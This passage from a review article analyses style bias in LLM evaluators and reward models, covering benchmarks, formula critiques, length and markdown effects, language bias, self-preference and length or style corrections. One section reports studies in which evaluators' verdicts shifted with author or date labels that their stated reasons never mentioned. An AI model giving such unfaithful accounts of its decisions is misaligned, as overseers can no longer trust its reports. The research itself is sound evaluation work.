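- Three change the substance. The "hollow" version loses its supporting content, the "flawed" version gains a logical weakness, and the "enriched" version gains real information.
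- Four combine several changes, such as flawed reasoning stated with great confidence.

Evaluators scored every variant for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did this once with no background literature, once with a fixed set of papers from the field, and once with 50 papers retrieved for each idea. Ji and colleagues then calculated three measures.

The Style Bias Index (SBI) is meant to capture how far a change of style moves the score. Writing J for the score that an evaluator gives to a version of an idea, the definition is:

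SBI = average of | (J(styled) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain)) |

The average is over ideas and the five scored qualities. The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance scores higher: enriched over plain, plain over hollow, and plain over flawed. The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain wording scores higher than a weak idea in persuasive wording. A good evaluator should have a low SBI and a high SRR and AWR.

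The results below are averages over the three literature conditions for four general-purpose models:

| Evaluator | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.639 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.369 | 0.617 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.278 | 0.457 | 0.567 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.979 | 0.143 | 0.117 |
| Average | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |

Ji and colleagues conclude from the averages that evaluators are sensitive to style and weak at recognising substance. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, accounts for much of this. Without it, the averages would be 0.43, 0.62 and 0.70.

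The SBI is also harder to interpret than its name suggests. The plain version's score appears twice in the formula with opposite signs, so it cancels:

SBI = average of | J(styled) − J(paraphrase) |

Suppose the plain version of an idea scores 6, the paraphrase 6.5 and a grand version 7.5. The formula gives |1.5 − 0.5| = 1. If the plain version had scored 3, the formula would give |4.5 − 3.5|, which is also 1. The index therefore measures the difference between the grand version's score and the paraphrase's, and the plain version's score does not affect it.

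That distance has no direction, since the formula takes absolute values. A style that raises every score by one point gets the same SBI as one that lowers every score by one point, or one that raises half the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point. The index also counts random variation as bias. If an evaluator had no style bias but each of its scores carried random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average gap between two equally good versions would be about 0.56 points, almost exactly the reported average. The real evaluators surely respond to style to some extent, but showing how much of the index comes from style would require a comparison between two ordinary paraphrases.

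Some of the effect is also legitimate, because a wordy text is less clear. Clarity had the highest SBI of the five qualities, at 1.185. If the five qualities count equally, leaving out clarity would lower the average SBI from 0.566 to about 0.41. Feasibility had the second-highest SBI, at 0.702, which is harder to justify because describing an idea differently doesn't make it more feasible.

A low SBI can also be a bad sign. An evaluator that gave every text a 6 would have an SBI of 0, because style would never change its score. Its SRR and AWR would also be 0, because it would never score the better text higher, and ties count as failures. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to review scientific papers, came close to this. With the fixed set of papers as background, its SBI was only 0.078, but its SRR and AWR were both 0. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a milder form of the same problem. Adding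 papers retrieved for each idea cut its SBI from 0.487 to 0.202, but its SRR also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40.

Ties also make the average SRR of 0.504 hard to interpret. It looks like guessing, but a careful evaluator could get a similar result if it often gave two versions the same whole-number score. Ties might explain why Qwen3.5-27B did worse than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

The AWR results give little support to the claim in the paper's title that style wins. If persuasive wording helped weak ideas much, evaluators should do worse on the AWR than on the SRR, but on average they did slightly better. This suggests that the evaluators mainly had trouble recognising differences in substance at all, although the two rates use different pairs, so the comparison doesn't rule out harm from persuasive wording.

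Ji and colleagues overstate the precision of these rates. The figures they give as standard errors equal p(1 − p)/100, which is the variance of a proportion p based on 100 comparisons. The standard error is the square root of that variance. For a rate of 0.51, it is 0.05, about twenty times the 0.0025 in the paper.

Two annotators checked whether the rewrites had preserved the ideas. In a table covering 240 pairs (the text mentions 320, with similar percentages), they judged the substance intact in 92.5% and the quality unchanged in 89.7%. For the most heavily promotional variant, they judged the quality unchanged in 82.5%. So in roughly one case in six, the annotators thought the hype had changed the quality of the proposal, and an evaluator that changed its score in those cases may have been right.

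The practical effect depends on how people use the scores. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, changing the style replaced 4.6% of the top 5 and 15.9% of the top 30. Any rewording would cause some turnover near a cut-off, but replacing about five ideas because of wording matters to a laboratory that can test only 30.

### Sarcasm, brevity and wrong facts

Another way to measure a style effect is to compare it with the effect of a factual error. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) did this in *Style Outweighs Substance*, using Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which an evaluator, in this case GPT-4o-mini, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. They took the answers of the best-scoring small model in their study, applied one alteration at a time to all of them, and calculated how much of the original score each alteration removed.

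| Change to the answers | Share of the score lost | A 40% win rate would become |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% | 37% |
| One important fact made false | 13% | 35% |
| As compressed as possible | 63% | 15% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% | 2% |

The last column is only an illustration. GPT-4o-mini made the stylistic changes, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claims, and the researchers inserted the false facts by hand. For example, they might change a statement that a condition always held to say that it never did.

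The brevity result fits earlier evidence from AlpacaEval, where asking for concise answers reduced the baseline model's win rate by 54%. In both cases, the shorter answers probably also left out some useful detail, since "as compressed as possible" is a severe instruction. The loss is therefore an upper limit on the bias against brevity.

The percentages for sarcasm and errors are hard to compare directly, because sarcasm affected whole answers while the error was a single changed fact. An assistant that is rude in every reply is also worse for most purposes, even if its facts are right. As for the 13%, GPT-4o-mini may have detected the errors and given them little weight, or it may have missed most of them. Only the first would be a preference for style over truth. The second would be a lack of knowledge, which a stronger evaluator or a reference answer might fix.

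People show a similar pattern. Wu and Aji, in *Style over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models* (2025), had crowd workers, experts and LLMs compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Readers easily notice short answers and bad grammar, but they have to know or check the facts to spot a false one. An evaluator that imitates typical human ratings will therefore also tend to penalise factual errors too lightly.

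Feuer and colleagues also asked four evaluators to score answers separately for five qualities and to give an overall verdict. Across the models they graded, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the score for style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

This is weaker evidence than the near-perfect figure suggests. The graded models ranged from GPT-4 down to one with 125 million parameters, which would do badly on almost everything, and across such a wide range most qualities rise and fall together. An evaluator may also form an overall impression first and then give a style score to match. The result shows that the style score added no information to the overall score, but not that style caused the overall score.

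### Evaluator scores and tests with right answers

If evaluators mostly reward style, the models they score highly may not do well on tests with fixed answers. Feuer and colleagues compared the rankings of eight leading models on two such tests (LiveBench and HELM), on Arena-Hard-Auto, and on Chatbot Arena, where people vote.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
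| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 |

According to the paper's abstract, evaluator preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. That claim is too strong, because these correlations are all positive. They are also very imprecise, because they come from only eight models. A measured correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. Human votes also agree only moderately with the fixed-answer tests, so part of the disagreement between LLM evaluators and these tests comes from the difference between what people like and what the tests measure. Only the rest is specific to LLM evaluators.

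Their training results are more persuasive. Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks, with more than 150,000 questions, into separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then trained three small models, already trained on example answers, on preference data.

| Starting model | Arena-Hard-Auto | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
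| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

In all three cases the evaluator's score rose by at least half while world knowledge fell slightly. The changes in instruction following are all within the margin of error, about 3.5 points. Magpie's score on Arena-Hard-Auto more than doubled, but its answers did not become better informed. It did become safer, and its answers may have improved in ways that none of the 19 benchmarks measures.

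### Newer evaluators

Many of the evaluators in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Some evidence suggests that newer models still respond heavily to surface features, at least on difficult material. *Style over Substance*, an unrelated paper that shares its main title with Wu and Aji's, tested evaluators including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash on conversations among several people. The evaluators' agreement with human judgments was close to random, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.11 and 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers concluded from controlled tests that the evaluators were classifying the style of the dialogue rather than assessing the conversation, although the evaluators could detect an extreme change of topic.

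Newer models also differ greatly from one another. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had evaluators score answers to questions about images, and then score the same answers with the question deleted and the image replaced by a black rectangle. The evaluator can then judge only how fluent and plausible the answer sounds, so the score should fall sharply. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 99% of the largest possible drop and Claude Opus 4.5's by 92%, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 20%. This shows that some recent evaluators will give a high score to an answer they can't check, though the experiment doesn't measure style bias directly because it doesn't vary style.

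### Language and dialect

The language of an answer can also change while its content stays the same. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 other languages. Seven evaluators, including GPT-5.1, had to pick the better of two answers to a question, one correct and one incorrect. In the main test, one answer was in English and the other in another language. The prompt told the evaluators not to consider the language.

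Zhou and colleagues define the preference for English as a difference in accuracy:

preference for English = accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when it is in the other language

If an evaluator is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% of the time when it is in Swahili, its preference for English is 0.20. When each language has the correct answer equally often, this preference equals the share of cases in which the evaluator picks the English answer minus the share in which it picks the Swahili one, which is Soumik's signed score.

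The measure separates preference from ability fairly well. An evaluator that couldn't read Swahili could still do equally well in both cases, by accepting the English answer when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. A gap between the two accuracies means the evaluator also accepts wrong answers because they are in English, or rejects right ones because they aren't in English.

When the question was in English, most evaluators favoured English answers over answers in most other languages. When the question was in the other language, the evaluators differed. Aya Expanse, a model designed for many languages, still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a multilingual model trained for grading, almost always favoured the language of the question. Zhou and colleagues chart the sizes of these preferences but give no summary number. The answers are short exam options, so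 the effect on whole essays could be larger or smaller.

When both answers were in the same language, the evaluators were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. These gaps were larger in subjects such as psychology and business than in mathematics and engineering. This is a difference in ability, not a style bias, but it has a similar effect on a student who writes an essay in Yoruba, because the grade is a less accurate measure of the work.

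Dialect can also affect scores. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English. The models also often gave the African American Language texts lower scores than equivalent texts in White Mainstream English. It is still unclear whether LLM evaluators that grade whole essays have a dialect bias of similar size.

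### Expressed uncertainty and code style

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested how evaluators score answers that contain phrases expressing doubt, such as "I'm not certain, but", or confidence. All the evaluators they tried, including GPT-4o, marked down answers with either kind of phrase, and the penalty was larger for doubt. This style bias is worrying because an answer that expresses justified doubt would lose to one that leaves it out. But confidence isn't purely a matter of style. A hedge makes a correct answer slightly less useful and a wrong answer less misleading, so a fair evaluator might treat the two differently. SciStyleBench includes an overconfident variant, but Ji and colleagues give no separate score for it.

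Program code is a good test case because two programs that do the same thing for every input are equally correct, whatever their variables are called. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), Moon, Hwang and colleagues changed variable names, comments and formatting in five programming languages without changing what the programs did. This affected every evaluator they tested. Some changes raised the scores for correctness and others lowered them, and asking the evaluator to write test cases before scoring did not solve the problem.

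### The effects side by side

The sizes in this table come from different measures, so only rows that use the same measure can be compared. The false fact gives a point of comparison for the rows around it, though it is not a style change.

| Feature | Direction | Size | Models tested | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown instead of prose | Favoured by four of five | Signed score 0.40 to 0.76; GPT-4o 0.10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o | Two people chose markdown 57% of the time, the models 53 to 97% |
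| Longer, padded answer | Depends on the model | Signed score −0.12 to +0.44 | The same five | None |
| Extreme compression | Lowers the score | 63% of the score lost | GPT-4o-mini | People also marked down short answers in a separate study |
| Sarcastic tone | Lowers the score | 96% of the score lost | GPT-4o-mini | None |
| Bland, repetitive wording | Lowers the score | 8% of the score lost | GPT-4o-mini | None |
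| One false fact | Lowers the score | 13% of the score lost | GPT-4o-mini | People were also lenient about errors in a separate study |
| Rhetoric in scientific ideas | Unknown, because the index has no sign | Average shift of 0.28 to 0.98 points, including noise | Qwen3.5-4B and 27B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama-3.1-8B | Two annotators judged the quality unchanged in about 90% of pairs |
| English instead of another language | Favoured by most, if the question is in English | No summary figure | GPT-5.1 and six open models | None |
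| African American Language | Often lowers the score | Accuracy about 4% lower | Reward models | Human preferences were the standard |
| Expressed uncertainty | Lowers the score | No summary figure | Several, including GPT-4o | None |
| Names, comments and layout in code | Both directions | Depends on the change | Several | Not needed, as the programs do the same thing |

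## Why do LLM evaluators reward style?

Researchers have offered four main explanations for these preferences. Evaluators may have learned them from training data in which formatted or longer answers usually won. Longer answers may contain more information. Evaluators may favour text they can easily predict. Grading instructions may include criteria, such as clarity, that partly depend on style. All four could be true at once, so evidence for one rarely counts against the others.

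### Learning from preference data

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual assumption about these labels, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(answer 1 is preferred) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

where r_1 and r_2 are the two answers' scores and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

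Suppose that part of the score is w × s, where s is 1 if the answer contains a list and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts w to make the labels more probable. For each pair, the adjustment is proportional to

(1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)) × (s_chosen − s_rejected)

The first factor is the probability the model gives to the rejected answer, so it is always positive. At the start of training it is about 1/2 for every pair. The weight w therefore rises if lists are more common among chosen answers than rejected ones, whatever the reason. Labellers may like lists, or writers who use lists may also know more about the subject.

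If the labellers were indifferent to lists and the rest of the model measured quality perfectly, the weight on lists, w, would later fall back to zero, because lists would no longer help predict the labels. But a list is much easier to detect than a factual error, so a real model will probably keep some of the weight.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset behind several popular reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, annotators chose the structured one 65.5% of the time. If structure were a reward model's only feature, its learned weight w would satisfy σ(w) = 0.655, which gives w = log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64. For two answers that differ only in structure, this model would give the structured one a 65.5% chance of being preferred, but a program that picks the higher-scoring answer would choose it every time. A modest imbalance in the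 data can therefore look like a near-unanimous preference in a test where only structure differs.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested the effect of training data directly. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a training set, then added back a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won. They trained a reward model on each mixture and gave each model 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting.

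| Formatted pairs added to the training data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About one added pair in 140 was enough to create a strong preference. Only the data changed, so this is good evidence that preference data can cause style bias, though the added pairs were completely one-sided and real data is less so. The 57.5% for bold text without any formatted pairs suggests that the underlying language model already favoured it, but with 200 pairs, chance could account for most of the difference from 50%.

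Changing the training data can also reduce the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models with extra pairs in which the answer with an exaggerated feature was labelled as worse. The average gap between the models' and people's preference for such features fell from 20.5 points to 10.0.

However, reward models don't simply copy their labellers. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and collected human votes on the results. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Structure was an exception. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs that tested it, so they seem to have learned a preference for lists that people do have.

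This explanation is less certain for general-purpose models that grade from a prompt. Developers usually train these on preference data too, but rarely publish the data. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emojis in about 87% of otherwise identical pairs, while people voting on Chatbot Arena showed no such preference. Either OpenAI's data differed from the Chatbot Arena votes, or GPT-4 Turbo acquired this preference in another way.

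### More information in longer answers

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects verdicts mainly because longer answers contain more. They split the quality Q of an answer z to an instruction x, as an evaluator e perceives it, into two parts:

Q_e(z|x) ∝ D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)

D is desirability, the probability that the evaluator accepts the answer. It depends on features such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the instruction is known.

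They tested the idea on AlpacaEval by comparing GPT-4's altered answers with its ordinary ones, with GPT-4 also serving as the evaluator. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Filling answers with broad, unrelated detail also lowered the win rate. Prompts asking for detail raised it and prompts asking for brevity lowered it, as Dubois and colleagues had found on the same benchmark. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together raised GPT-4's win rate from 50% to 70.2%.

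GPT-4 evidently doesn't reward length for its own sake. But a request for detail changes an answer's length, content and probably its layout, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of information. The formula is also hard to refute, because desirability covers almost everything except information. When the pasted answers lost, Hu and colleagues attributed the loss to lower consistency, which is part of desirability.

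But the padding tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Soumik show that some evaluators reward length even when it adds no information. A difference in information also can't explain a preference for markdown over prose when both versions have the same content.

To separate the effects of length and content, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, estimated the effects of length and unique content (content that the other answer lacks) in a single regression on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Among human researchers, one standard deviation more unique content made an answer 4.2 points more likely to win, and length had no significant effect. Unique content had a much larger effect on all four LLM evaluators. Gemma and Qwen also strongly favoured longer answers when unique content was held constant, while Skywork, a model trained specifically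 to compare answers, hardly did.

Evaluators seem to prefer longer responses partly because they contain more information, though how much this matters varies by evaluator. The evidence is correlational. The measure of unique content would also count false or irrelevant statements, so an evaluator that rewards it may not be rewarding useful information.

### Familiar text

An evaluator may also favour text that resembles what it would write. Chatbots often write in markdown, so markdown answers should resemble their own output. If so, an evaluator should favour text with low perplexity under its own model, and evaluators that write in different styles should favour different styles.

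The idea grew out of work on self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measure it on Chatbot Arena data as a difference between two rates of agreement with people:

self-preference = agreement when people chose the evaluator's own answer − agreement when people chose the other answer

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other. The difference between these rates, 0.52, was the largest among eight models.

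The figure is hard to interpret because people chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. Suppose GPT-4's answer was better in 95% of pairs, and people chose the worse answer 10% of the time. A perfect evaluator would agree with people in 99% of the cases where they chose GPT-4's answer, but in only 32% of the others, since most of those would be human mistakes. Its self-preference would be 0.67 even though it had no bias.

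To test the effect of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared the evaluator's verdicts with people's in each group. Most of the models favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four of the original six did so more strongly than people did. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same pattern in a further test. For most models, whether the evaluator had written the answer also made little difference once perplexity was the same. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text. They didn't test this on GPT-4, which had the largest measured self-preference, because they couldn't obtain perplexities from it.

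An evaluator can prefer both predictable text and informative text, even though predictable text contains less information per token. Perplexity is an average per token, while information adds up over the whole text, so a longer answer can be both more predictable and more informative. If we measure information by how unpredictable the tokens are, an answer of 100 tokens with a perplexity of 4 contains 200 bits, and an answer of 200 tokens with a perplexity of 3 contains about 317.

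*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of unequal quality by keeping the answers the same and changing the evaluator. Four families of open models graded one another's answers, and no evaluator graded its own text. Yi's answers, for example, received 49.7% support from the Yi evaluator and 42.1% on average from the other three. Answers from all four families received more support from their own family's evaluator, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

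Text from the same family was also more predictable to the evaluator, with a perplexity of about 2 compared with 4 for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference, because some other property could make a text both easier to predict and better liked.

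### Evidence against familiarity

Zhou and colleagues compared answers in different languages to test whether the evaluator preferred English only because of its lower perplexity. The correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in preference. Adding the answer's language to the regression improved its predictions, especially for Yoruba and much less for Chinese. At the same perplexity, the evaluator still favoured English.

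This shows familiarity isn't the whole explanation, but a correlation of that size is still substantial for individual verdicts. The true relationship may also be stronger. To calculate perplexity, Zhou and colleagues had another model rewrite each exam answer in the evaluator's own style, which they acknowledge could add noise. Such noise would make perplexity look less important than it is and language more important.

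In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the models' own writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences. The models then graded all the sets from 1 to 7 without seeing which model had chosen them. Seven of the ten scored their own sets higher on average. But this preference disappeared when Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the graders, and left out two models that gave nearly everything the same scores.

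However, the same set scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt labelled it as the evaluator's own selection than when it labelled it as another model's. Whether the label was true made no significant difference. In a second experiment, with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility, so evaluators don't simply favour work labelled as their own.

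Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity can't explain these results, because a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it and the labels changed scores while the sets stayed the same. The label result shows that evaluators respond to claims about authorship as well as to text, but familiarity could still affect their scores when the text differs. The blind result is a weak test of familiarity because every set used sentences from the same pool and the researchers didn't measure perplexity. A model can consistently choose certain kinds of plot without finding the sentences easier to predict.

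### Vague grading criteria

Some apparent style bias may come from instructing evaluators to reward "helpful" or "clear" answers, since layout legitimately contributes to both qualities. If so, style should matter less when the criteria are narrower.

Data from Zhang and colleagues fits this prediction. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gives an overall preference, the preferred answers were 36% longer on average than the rejected ones. The difference was 13% in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the answer with the higher average score was preferred. But the answers in the two datasets also differ. One answer in every AlpacaEval pair comes from a strong baseline model, which wins most comparisons against weaker models and may also write longer answers.

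Narrower criteria don't remove every style preference. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several named qualities, had no preference for lists in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but it chose bold text over otherwise identical plain text 98% of the time.

Telling an evaluator to ignore a feature seems to do little. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction against length bias, at least 97% of each evaluator's verdicts stayed the same. If vague wording were the main cause of length bias, we would expect more verdicts to change. The instruction might still have worked if length had decided only a few verdicts, but Gemma and Qwen's strong preference for length suggests that it decided more.

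### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The four causes could easily reinforce one another. People may prefer longer answers because they are often more informative, so models trained on preference data learn to write at length. Long answers then become familiar to the models, and a vague grading prompt lets them reward what is familiar. In data from such a process, length, information, perplexity and human preference are correlated, so identifying which one matters requires changing one at a time, because a regression can't reliably separate them.

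| Explanation | What to change | What to keep the same | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | How often formatted answers win in training | The rest of the training | The preference for formatting rises and falls with that share |
| Information | The number of relevant facts | Length and layout | The answer with more facts wins |
| Familiarity | How predictable the evaluator finds the text | The text and the evaluator's ability | The same text scores higher when it is more predictable |
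| Vague criteria | The grading instructions | The answers and the evaluator | Narrower instructions reduce the effect of style |

Zhang and colleagues came closest to running the first of these experiments, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Awuni and colleagues say the familiarity experiment is the missing test of their own results. Making the text less predictable could also make it worse, so it would be cleaner to change the evaluator. Researchers could train one copy of a model on unlabelled markdown and another on unlabelled plain prose, check that both still grade facts equally well, and have them score the same answers. If each copy favoured the format it had seen more often, familiarity would have to be the cause, since neither copy had received new preference labels.

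### Whether evaluators mention what moved them

The causes would be much easier to find if evaluators reported them accurately. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether they do, using labels that an evaluator could easily mention. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of explanatory answers from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence in the prompt labelled each text with a supposed author or date, and the researchers then swapped the labels.

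When the first Reddit answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first in 72 of the 100 pairs. With the dates swapped, it chose the first in 42, so at least 30 verdicts depended on the dates. GPT-4o also favoured answers attributed to an expert over answers attributed to an unknown source, by 18 points. The labels didn't appear in either model's stated reasons, which were about qualities such as clarity and completeness.

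The experiment's design makes this omission less surprising. The prompt instructed the evaluators to consider correctness and clarity, so citing the date as a reason would have gone against the instructions. The evaluators also had to give their verdict before their reason, so the reason could only justify a choice they had already made.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models and more kinds of label, including the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most models still almost never mentioned the labels. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points when the dates were swapped, but none of its reasons mentioned the dates. The two exceptions were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, which mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons on the Reddit answers. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points,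 so mentioning a label did not stop it from influencing them.

How often a model mentions a cue is an imperfect measure of its honesty. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't name a hint that influenced the answer. Automated counts of these mentions can also be wrong. In a check against 100 human annotations, one LLM detector found only 31% of the real acknowledgements, and only 36% of those it reported were real. For a detector based on GPT-4o, 80% of the reported acknowledgements were real.

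*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) offers a test that doesn't rely on the evaluator's own account. It calls an evaluator cue-invariant if changing an irrelevant cue, while the evidence stays the same, changes neither its decision nor the measurable properties of its explanation.

Style makes an evaluator's stated reasons even harder to interpret than labels do. An evaluator that writes "this answer is better organised" may be naming the cue that influenced its choice, applying a legitimate criterion, or both. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, the evaluators that chose the repetitive answer praised its detail, which was close to the real cause of their choice.

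## Can style be separated from substance in an evaluator's verdict?

### When style should count

Whether style should affect a grade depends on what the text is for. Bullet points make a condolence letter worse, and a lesson for beginners is worse if they can't follow it, even if every sentence is true. But layout doesn't affect whether a mathematical proof is valid. One useful test is to imagine changing only the style. The grade should change if the text would then do its job better or worse; otherwise, any change in the grade is style bias.

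The same stylistic feature can be legitimate in one task and a nuisance in another. Arena had an LLM label the tone of chatbot answers and compared the labels with the public's votes. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena thinks this is likely due to prompts such as "Roast me", which ask for insults. Sarcasm is part of a good answer to such a prompt, but not to a question about tax.

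### What human votes can settle

If the goal is to predict what readers will like, human votes are the right standard, and an evaluator that favours markdown more than readers do is wrong. But votes can't show that readers are right to reward a feature. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on users' choices between two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they associate the wait with careful thought.

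Some voting habits are clearly biases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that voters in one of its newer formats favoured whichever model appeared on the left. So to find out whether an evaluator rewards substance, researchers need something besides popular votes, such as answer keys, expert checks, or pairs of texts in which they planted the flaw themselves.

Once they have decided which effects are unwanted, researchers can correct the scores afterwards, change how the evaluator reaches its verdict, or give it information about the style of the text. (They can also rewrite the text before grading, which a later section covers.)

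### Correcting for length in AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues designed their correction to answer a hypothetical question: what would the win rate be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's? They first fit a regression to the evaluator's verdicts:

P(m beats b on x) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

The first term is the difference in general strength between the tested model m and the baseline b. The second depends on d/s, where d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length matters less when an answer is already much longer. The third term allows for the difficulty γ_x of each instruction. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction and average the results.

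Suppose the strength term is −0.4, φ is 1, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, the evaluator chooses the tested model with probability σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, the probability falls to σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model was ahead only because its answer was longer.

The correction makes the benchmark much harder to game with length. Prompting the baseline model for brevity or detail moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this could be chance (p = 0.07).

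The correction worked less well for some other models. An older version of GPT-4 scored 9.4% with brief answers and 23.2% with detailed ones before the correction, and 21.6% and 33.8% after it. The detailed answers still scored about 1.6 times as high as the brief ones, down from 2.5 times. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since detailed answers often contain more information.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

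Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, adds four style features to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4 )

Here β is a model's strength, and each z compares the two answers on length in tokens or on the number of headers, bold elements or lists. Each z is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, (A − B)/(A + B), and then rescaled. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much less between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (0.02 before rescaling) than between answers of 40 and 20 (0.33). The style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by β alone.

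Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the three markdown features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. In an otherwise even contest, one extra unit of rescaled length raises the chance of winning to 56%, while one extra unit of lists raises it to only 51%. Controlling for style dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

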